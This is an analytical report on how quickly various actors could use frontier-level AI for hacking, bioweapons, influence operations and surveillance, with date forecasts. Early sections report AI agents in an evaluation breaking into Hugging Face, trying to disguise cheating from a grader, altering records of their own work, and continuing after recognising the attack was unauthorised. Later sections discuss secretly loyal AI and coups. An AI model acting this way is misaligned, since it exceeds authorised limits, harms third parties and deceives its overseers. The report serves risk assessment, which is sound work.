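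The investigators looked for a motive in the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Within hours, the agents had learned how to generate the right flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of the test and concluded that a grader would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained improperly, so they spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, and others tried to alter the records of their own work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents put their own tasks at risk to find out how the scoring worked.

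The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other runs of the same test. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents wanted to learn about the grader more than they wanted to steal answers, the motive that the first public accounts described. The agents had misunderstood the test, because OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained the flag.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some wrote that the attack was unauthorised but carried on, and a few refused to take part. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents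 obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories before the intrusion ended on 13 July.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company had missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI had not applied its software for monitoring agents' reasoning to these tests. It calculates that the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

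OpenAI set the dates in scope for METR's investigation and could redact anything not already public. The investigators had agreed with the company to answer only seven questions and could not run the main model themselves. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the scope far too narrow, and one denied that the report was independent. The investigators reply that, apart from redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. There is little doubt that the break-in happened, because the victim reported it before OpenAI did. The account of motive is less certain, because the investigators had to rely on AI models to read most of the records.

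### Similar accidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the security firm Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about.

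The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, but it reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

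Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular said the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). Britain's AI Security Institute has recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

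In all three companies' break-ins, people gave an agent an attacker's task and failed to contain it. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws, then found more at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models used an open connection and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Only the OpenAI case is therefore evidence of level 3 ability against real systems.

### What a developer could field on purpose

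A developer that wanted to attack somebody could do better than OpenAI's agents did by accident. It wouldn't need to break out of its own sandbox, and it could choose a valuable target and keep the agents focused on it. Its specialists could also check results and stop the agents from obstructing one another, which happened often in July. OpenAI expects attackers to refine such groups of agents and use them deliberately in more sophisticated attacks.

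Many of the seven hundred agents repeated each other's work, so their number is not directly comparable to the thousand people in RAND's top tier of attackers. They also attracted attention, and Hugging Face shut them out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, which would be a poor result for an espionage operation. A developer also lacks the legal cover that RAND assumes attackers in its top tiers have. The break-in is strong evidence that a leading developer could get into a well-run technology company within days, but it provides no evidence that the developer could stay there.

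Ordinary customers could not easily repeat the attack. OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's staff can run the models without those protections, and often have good reason to during evaluations.

### Models that only the developer has

Developers also use models that outsiders cannot rent. In August Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but its staff used heavily for coding and other agent work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and it initially limited the model's strongest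 abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

By November the gap had apparently grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. They described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

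These accounts are anonymous and give no test scores, so we can't estimate a lag from them. They fit what the companies have said publicly. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the events of July support that claim.

If developers stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would find it harder to rent or distil them. But the developers' lead over everyone else would grow, and fewer outsiders would know how large it was. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened in a private research environment, before the point at which a government could review the model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators focus on the terms of a model's release and give too little attention to how people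 deploy it.

### Misuse by a developer's leaders or staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that did this work could remove that check if they were loyal to one person. Someone might also give an AI system a secret loyalty that its other users could not detect. A few officials might also have exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at hacking, weapons development and strategy.

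The last of these possibilities is closest to the present. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that only a small number of its staff used the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it also leaves fewer people to notice misuse. OpenAI did not know for nine days that its own agents had broken into another company. An employee who had deliberately directed them at a target might have gone undetected for as long. OpenAI has since required monitoring of the agents' reasoning in tests of this kind, which should make it much harder for such misuse to go undetected.

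A coup needs far more than hacking. The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in several fields, and Mills reports that even the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. Controlling computer networks would not by itself give a company's chief executive control of an army. An exclusive lead may also be short, since an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-building within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, which suggests that a plot involving many employees would be hard to keep quiet, although plotters would use AI to involve fewer of them.

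A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different difficulty, that a plotter who relied on AI systems to take power would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. Misaligned systems might then take power themselves. This could deter a careful plotter, but a careless one could lose control of the systems and do even more damage.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would also help against lesser abuses, such as an employee hacking for money. No case of either kind is publicly documented.

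Developers already have a milder form of power. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* observes that deciding who gets access to frontier models gives a private company influence that nobody has worked out how to govern. When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, it also chose who could find and repair their flaws first.

### Contractors and spyware sellers

A hacking contractor carries out operations for its customers or supplies them with the people and tools to do so. A spyware seller provides a finished product that infects a chosen phone or computer and sends back data. Both let a state buy abilities it can't develop itself.

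Public evidence of how contractors use AI is scarce. The Chinese contractor whose platforms the US Justice Department seized in August had automated its scanning without AI agents. A contractor may have run the AI-assisted campaign that Hunt.io exposed in June, but nobody has shown this. Contractors should still be able to run a level 1 campaign, since a lone criminal managed one with a free harness and a cheap model.

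Spyware sellers are better documented, though not as users of AI. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), from the American think tank Atlantic Council, mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries. Their best products are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. In December 2025 and January 2026, one such attack infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student movement with Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group (The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026)). Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, linked infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to targeted adverts that delivered Candiru's spyware without a click, according to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026).

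These infections show that the sellers have specialists who can turn a flaw into a dependable attack, which is the scarcest skill at level 3. They do not show that sellers use AI now, because sellers were building zero-click exploits years before AI models could help. Such a team could use GLM-5.3 to search for flaws and then finish the exploits by hand. The team would have a strong reason to run the model privately, so outsiders would probably not know if sellers were already doing this.

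AI could also hurt the sellers' business. An exploit loses most of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw, and defenders are now using AI to find the flaws that spyware depends on in phones and browsers. Sellers may need AI just to replace exploits as quickly as they lose them.

A state without a laboratory can buy an exploit from a seller that writes it, maintains it and often supplies the servers, so the state only has to choose the victims. One seller that learned to build exploits with AI could therefore strengthen many states within months, including those with no hackers of their own. Those states could do the same harm without acquiring a model or learning to run the operation. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential connectors in this market and warns that current policy largely misses them because they are so opaque. Watching which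 states have laboratories would also miss these sales.

*‘You want to control your own AI’* (Collins, 2026) reports that Shalev Hulio, NSO's co-founder and former chief executive, now advises governments to run their own AI models and rely less on American companies. Hulio has a commercial interest in the subject as a founder of Dream, the security firm that reported the near-autonomous attack on Taiwan's government. That interest is a reason for some caution about Dream's claim that the attack was unprecedented.

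### Industrial espionage by ordinary companies

No well-documented public case shows a company using an AI agent to break into a competitor. In the nearest large-scale accusation, Anthropic claims that Chinese rivals distilled its models using fake accounts rather than break-ins, and critics call distillation normal practice in the industry (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). GTG-1002 targeted technology and chemical companies, whose secrets would interest competitors, but Anthropic attributed that campaign with high confidence to a state-sponsored group. Beijing says it does not support hacking, and there is no public evidence that a company ordered the campaign.

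Companies hacked one another before AI. In 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million fine in the United States after its staff repeatedly used a former employee's passwords to get into a rival's systems. An AI agent would make such an operation cheaper and could try many more ways in, but Ticketmaster's staff had little need for one because they already had passwords that worked.

The legal risk is large compared with the cost of the attack. Under US federal law, a person who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison. A company can face a fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater, and the victim can also sue. Even accidents have consequences. OpenAI's has led to lawsuits and official inquiries, and Meta received a letter of concern from a US senator two days after its disclosure (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026)).

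A company that steals a secret also has to use it to profit from it. A copied design may reveal the theft when the product goes on sale, and a court can then demand the company's internal records. Large companies with shareholders and foreign customers have the most to lose from being caught. The risk is less of a deterrent for a company that is failing, whose government tolerates the theft of foreign secrets, or that can hire a contractor and avoid asking about methods.

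These deterrents depend on someone identifying the company responsible, and AI agents may make that harder. An intrusion that combines Artex with a DeepSeek model leaves much the same traces whether a criminal, a state or a competitor paid for it.

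## Biological weapons, influence operations and surveillance

The best open-weight models are four or five months behind the leading models in hacking. For a skilled attacker facing a hard target, that lag strongly affects how soon an attack is possible, because almost all the other work is also done on computers. Other harmful operations need things that no model can supply, such as a laboratory, an audience or a country's telephone records. If those take longer to get than the model does, or if an older model is good enough, the lag has little effect on how soon the operation is possible.

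### Biological weapons and the trial with novices

AI can replace some of the reading, planning and expert advice that go into a biological weapon. It can't provide materials, a working laboratory or people with practical laboratory skills, and somebody still has to test the product. A hacker often learns within seconds whether an exploit works and can try again for almost nothing, whereas each attempt in a laboratory can take days or weeks.

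*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

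Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

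The trial can't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result shows that the models of mid-2025 could not make most beginners competent within eight weeks. The models often gave participants wrong answers on the task that needed the most detailed design. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading instructions for it.

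A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the work. But newer models might help more, and so might longer practice, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

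The hackers behind GTG-1002 began their campaign within weeks of the trial's end, and a commercial model of that period did most of their hands-on work. The comparison is loose because the hackers were professionals, unlike the trial's participants. It still suggests that a model's abilities produce results much faster when the whole task takes place on a computer.

### Anthropic's thresholds and state programmes

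Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 put the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

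The CB-1 finding is compatible with the trial's results. Hong and colleagues tested models about a year older and measured what beginners achieved, while Anthropic judged what a model could do for someone.

The higher threshold matters more for states, but a state could benefit a good deal from a model that falls short of it. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet still placed it below CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company had changed the threshold from helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support to replacing world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, and a model that made a good team much faster could stay below it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos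 5.1, also points out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on tests that people have to run.

A result for novices is therefore weak evidence about a state programme. According to Anthropic, the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Such a programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so it may be able to make a known weapon without AI. Its specialists could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which Hong and colleagues think novices often can't do. AI might help them most in designing something new, but they would still have to make and test it.

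Renting a model to help develop biological weapons has become difficult. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said in September that it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Open-weight models are easier to misuse, although filtering their training data is a more promising defence against biological weapons than against hacking.

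### Influence operations

In covert influence operations, AI now does much of the writing, translation and planning that once required a staff. Anthropic reports that one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its politics to suit its clients. Anthropic also traced campaigns to Iranian state propaganda bodies and, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

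OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a state operation in unusual detail, based on the ChatGPT use of a person OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports describe 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm the use of those models, but it found posts that matched the campaign.

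Few people seem to have noticed the campaign's posts. The most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. By the user's count, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. However, views are a poor measure of harassment, which can work even if only the target sees it. According to the same reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up after operators targeted them and their families.

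Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for a campaign confined to one platform, to Category Six. A Category Three campaign has begun to reach real communities on several platforms, and a Category Four campaign has reached the mainstream media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign that built a fake think tank, with copied research and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, but found only a small audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, about data centres and tariffs, and finds that neither broke out. This finding is more credible because OpenAI builds data centres and has an interest in presenting opposition to them as foreign.

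| Operation | Who ran it, according to the developer | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) | Accounts likely from China | One platform, no breakout | One |
| 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | A French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, little engagement | Two |
| False think tank (OpenAI) | Accounts very likely from Russia | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
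| "Fish Food" (OpenAI) | Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network | A main channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High Three |
| "No Bell" (OpenAI) | An account likely from Russia | Few followers, but articles on African news sites | Low Four |

The operations that reached the most people already had followers or got editors to publish their work. The "Fish Food" operation provides the best evidence that the writing mattered less than access to an audience. Its main user generated seven posts for X from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online under different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57. This is only one batch, but the same model wrote every post.

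No published study compares the same campaign run with a weaker and a stronger model. The 2026 reports show no sign that newer models have widened the reach of these operations. However, developers mostly see the campaigns that use their own services, and they shut down some of those early.

Some campaigns do reach a large audience. On 20 October 2026, a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused a candidate for the US Senate in Texas of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a very similar accusation against another politician in the previous election. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the claim. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for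 US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that in an earlier test, chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. Propagandists who spread falsehoods this way rely on the models the public uses, so they do not need a good model of their own.

Sources familiar with the US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was the state most active in influence operations before the November elections, and that China and Iran were also running them. The effect on votes is hard to measure. China's embassy said it opposes spreading disinformation for political purposes, and the Russian embassy did not respond.

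### Surveillance and repression

A government that wants to watch its own people already has access to data that an outside attacker would have to steal. It can order telephone companies to hand over records, match them with identity registers, and send police to act on the results. It used to lack enough staff to read everything. An AI system can do that reading without being especially advanced, because most of the work is translating, summarising and sorting.

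The case of Mali shows how little a state may need to build a mass surveillance system. Anthropic reports that a single consultant, probably working with the country's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on any telephone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from that function. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which used whatever models the service could run on its own computers. Claude had already done the engineering, which is harder than the daily work left to those models.

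According to Anthropic, a religious affairs intelligence unit in China shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Two Iranian units, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to the country's domestic security forces, used Claude to build surveillance tools. One analyzed 155,216 posts on X and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them. He thought AI was making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

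A better model would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes mostly harm the people under surveillance. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that one in 10,000 of Mali's 25 million SIM cards belonged to someone the state was looking for, and that the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. It would wrongly flag about 250,000 cards while searching for 2,500. Such a system would be useless to a court that demanded evidence, but a government that rules partly through fear might accept the errors.

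People under surveillance also can't protect themselves by repairing a flaw, as a company can after a break-in. They can encrypt their messages, but the Malian system flags people who do. An old hacking model can become obsolete as defenses improve, but an old surveillance model keeps working as long as the state controls the data.

Spying on people abroad is harder, since the state has to collect the data itself and win the trust of strangers. Anthropic describes an operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect, seeking information about Uyghur fighters. The company thought, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. This kind of language skill depends on the model, but it no longer requires one of the best models.

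Democracies have laws against much of this, though a developer's own limits probably add little, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

### Where the lag matters most

The table ranks the four kinds of operation by how much the wait for a better model determines when an actor could carry them out.

| Rank | Operation | What an actor with a suitable model still needs | How far the model lag sets the date |
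|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacking | Skilled operators and a way in | A great deal for new exploits, hardly at all for known weaknesses |
| 2 | Biological weapons | Materials, a laboratory, practical skill and testing | Somewhat for new weapons, little for known ones |
| 3 | Influence operations | An audience, or accounts and outlets that already have one | Little |
| 4 | Surveillance at home | Data, and officials willing to use it | Hardly at all, because adequate models are already available |

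It is least certain where biological weapons fit. If a developer announced a model above the higher threshold, the number of months before an open-weight model matched it would matter much more to a state that already had the laboratories.

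## Turning the evidence into dates

Hacking depends on the quality of the model more than other harmful operations do, so an analyst can turn a measured lag into a date by simple addition. The earliest date on which an actor could mount an attack is

T = T₀ + d + b,

where T₀ is the date on which somebody first demonstrated the ability, d is the shortest delay among the actor's routes to a model that has it, and b is the time the actor then needs to build that model into operations.

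T₀ is usually the date of a public announcement. The developer had the ability before then, so T₀ is too late a date for anyone with access to its internal models.

Because d is the shortest of several delays, closing or slowing a route changes the date only if that route was the fastest. Suppose a state could download an open-weight model after five months or train its own after nine. Then d is five months, and an export control that added six months to the training would not change it.

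The last term can be close to zero, because an actor can prepare before the model arrives. If preparation takes p months and starts h months before the model is available, then b = max(p − h, 0). A group that already runs agents on an older model may need to change only one setting, though Japan's AI Safety Institute had to change three harness settings before GLM-5.3 scored well on its exploit test.

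### Backwards from GLM-5.3

The best test of the method is a case whose outcome is already partly known. In April 2026, Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview could build working exploits on its own, and GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that has come closest to matching it.

| Step | Date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Known |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Known |
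| Z.ai releases the full weights | About the start of September 2026 | Known to within a week or so |
| GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits | On release | Assumed, and testers disagree |
| Somebody uses GLM-5.3 in a reported attack | Late September 2026 | Known, but only as a secondary model |
| Somebody uses GLM-5.3 to build a new exploit for a real attack | No public case by 5 December 2026 | Unknown |

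The weights came out after a delay of just under five months. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That is true on their own test, but on the Japanese institute's test GLM-5.3 completed only about a third as many exploits as Mythos Preview. If the Japanese test is the better measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, when Barry still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The delay would then have been more than six months and still growing.

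The attacks on South Korean banks give a figure for b, though for an easier kind of attack. They ran from late September to early October, according to Coker, so the attacker had GLM-5.3 working within about a month of its release. But the attacker used it only to supplement DeepSeek's model in some extra coding sessions. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike puts much of the blame on the banks' defences. So a person of modest skill can add a new model to a level 1 campaign in less than a month. Nobody has measured how long it takes to start producing new exploits with the same model.

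Two other cases suggest that a competent team would need weeks or a few months. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) published their six Firefox exploits in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* on 29 October, about eight weeks after the weights came out. These were "one-click" exploits, which work once the victim follows a link, and the researchers did not have to find a victim or avoid detection. The suspected Chinese group broke into firewalls through the PHP flaws four days after the fixes appeared, but it already had its models and hacking platform ready, and its people seem to have done much of the exploit work themselves.

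If b is one to three months for a capable group without its own model, such a group could build exploits at the level of Mythos Preview starting sometime between October and December 2026 (April plus five months, plus one to three more). It could therefore be doing so now. Nobody has reported a case, but that is weak evidence against it because the period has barely ended.

### Forwards from the models of November 2026

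Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general ability in November 2026. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. If that lag holds, an open-weight model should match the November models between March and June 2027.

The same lag would have worked for Mythos Preview. Counting four to seven months from April gives August to November 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of that period. This is a fair test of the method because AISI measured the lag before GLM-5.3 existed. AISI did not make this prediction itself, and it warned that its result could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The six-to-ten-month lag it had measured for 2025 would have given October at the earliest. This is only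 one success, and it counts only if GLM-5.3 is close enough to Mythos Preview.

Counting points on an index gives a similar date. Epoch AI equates a four-month lag in general ability with eight points, or two points a month. On its separate hacking index, the leading models improved at the same rate, from 157 in March to 171 by October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking index. If open-weight models also gain two points a month, one would reach 171 five and a half months after GLM-5.3's announcement, at the end of January 2027. If the November models scored 175, which is plausible, an open-weight model would match them at the end of March.

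The table adds the time each kind of actor would need to use such a model for new exploits. No published source gives these ranges. They are extrapolated from the lags above, and the figures for building the model into operations rest mostly on judgement.

| Actor | Delay to a model | Time to build it in | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state with its own AI developers, such as China | 3–7 months | 0–1 month | February to July 2027 |
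| State with a hacking service but no AI laboratory | 4–7 months | 1–3 months | April to September 2027 |
| Contractor | 4–7 months | 1–4 months | April to October 2027 |
| Novice | 4–7 months | 6–12 months | September 2027 to June 2028 |

The table omits the United States because its government can already use the November models. China's delay starts a month earlier than the others' because a Chinese service might get a domestic model before its public release, as it could have done with GLM-5.3 in August. Contractors get a slightly longer delay than a state service because they usually have fewer exploit specialists, but some will be faster than the states that hire them.

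A novice can download the model on the same day as everyone else but then has to wait for somebody to package it into a tool. The only precedent for this wait is the harness. GTG-1002 had to build its own in September 2025, and Artex offered one for free in the summer of 2026, nine to eleven months later. The next wait could be shorter because toolmakers can now use a model to write these tools. Novices do not have to wait to attack known weaknesses.

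The true date has perhaps a two-in-three chance of falling within the range for each of the first three actors, and about an even chance for the novice. The ranges also do not account for how well the exploits would work by then. Defenders will have had the November models for months and used them to repair some of the same flaws. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

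### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a 2025 assessment looking ahead to 2027, summarised in Koch's *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent, and would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack. Both have happened, and that time now averages less than a day. The judgement about frequency was a safe one, because the centre did not specify how large the increase would be.

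The centre made a riskier prediction about who would benefit. According to Koch, it thought that for the time being only the most skilled attackers could make full use of frontier AI in sophisticated operations, and that many others would adapt commercial and open-source models. The assessment has another year to run, and this view still looks right for new exploits. But it quickly became outdated for supervised campaigns, because the lone hacker in the OALABS case got into at least 14 companies with two of the leading models of late 2025.

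Koch's May 2026 forecast was too slow. It said that in 18 to 36 months, so no earlier than November 2027, criminal services would package agentic attacks and capable actors would use AI to research flaws and develop exploits. Google reported a criminal zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI in the same month as the forecast, and Artex was free to download by the end of the summer. Koch may have meant the date when such things become routine, in which case the forecast could still come true. Koch was right about how criminals would get these abilities, expecting most to buy or borrow them in packaged form without becoming experts. The South Korean attacker did much the same.

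Also in May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months (November 2026 to May 2027). If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, it arrived about two months earlier than they predicted. Otherwise, it is too early to judge their forecast.

Others announced parity too early. At the end of June, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report in which security researchers said GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. The security company Semgrep had also found GLM-5.2 better than Claude Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. Those results may well be correct, but they don't support the headline's claim of general parity, because finding flaws doesn't measure the ability to exploit them. About a week later, CAISI found that the model's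 hacking ability was about that of Opus 4.6, and on ExploitBench it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Uren wrote in the same week that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer, but gave no date. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general ability of leading models within a year. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model at the level of Mythos Preview would fit on a powerful home computer by about April 2027. GLM-5.3 is still far too large to run on a home computer.

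Both forecasts that gave a number of months were too long, Koch's by more than a year and Anthropic's by at most two months. This is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the earlier half of each range in the table, but two forecasts are too few to justify moving the ranges.

### What would move the dates

**The leaders could make a jump that followers cannot match.** At two points a month, a follower needs five more months for every extra ten points the leaders gain. If the November models scored 185 on the hacking index instead of 175, the open-weight equal would arrive at the end of August 2027. But a jump need not lengthen the lag. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploit-building, and GLM-5.3 came close to it within five months. A jump would be more likely to lengthen the lag if it came from a much larger base model, because a follower needs far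 more chips and time to build a new base than to train an old one further. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of that model's gains to further training on an old base, which a follower can repeat quickly.

**Chinese limits on open releases.** These would hardly affect China's own date. But because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a lasting restriction could postpone the other three dates indefinitely, whereas a pause like Z.ai's would delay them by only two weeks. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai already planned to limit its most sensitive hacking functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme. If Chinese developers offered their best models only in that way, a state without a laboratory would need a Chinese company's permission to use them, and the lag would no longer determine its date. The state could still train GLM-5.3 further, or wait for a developer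 elsewhere to release something better. The restriction would have to cover every leading Chinese developer, because a single open release would undo it.

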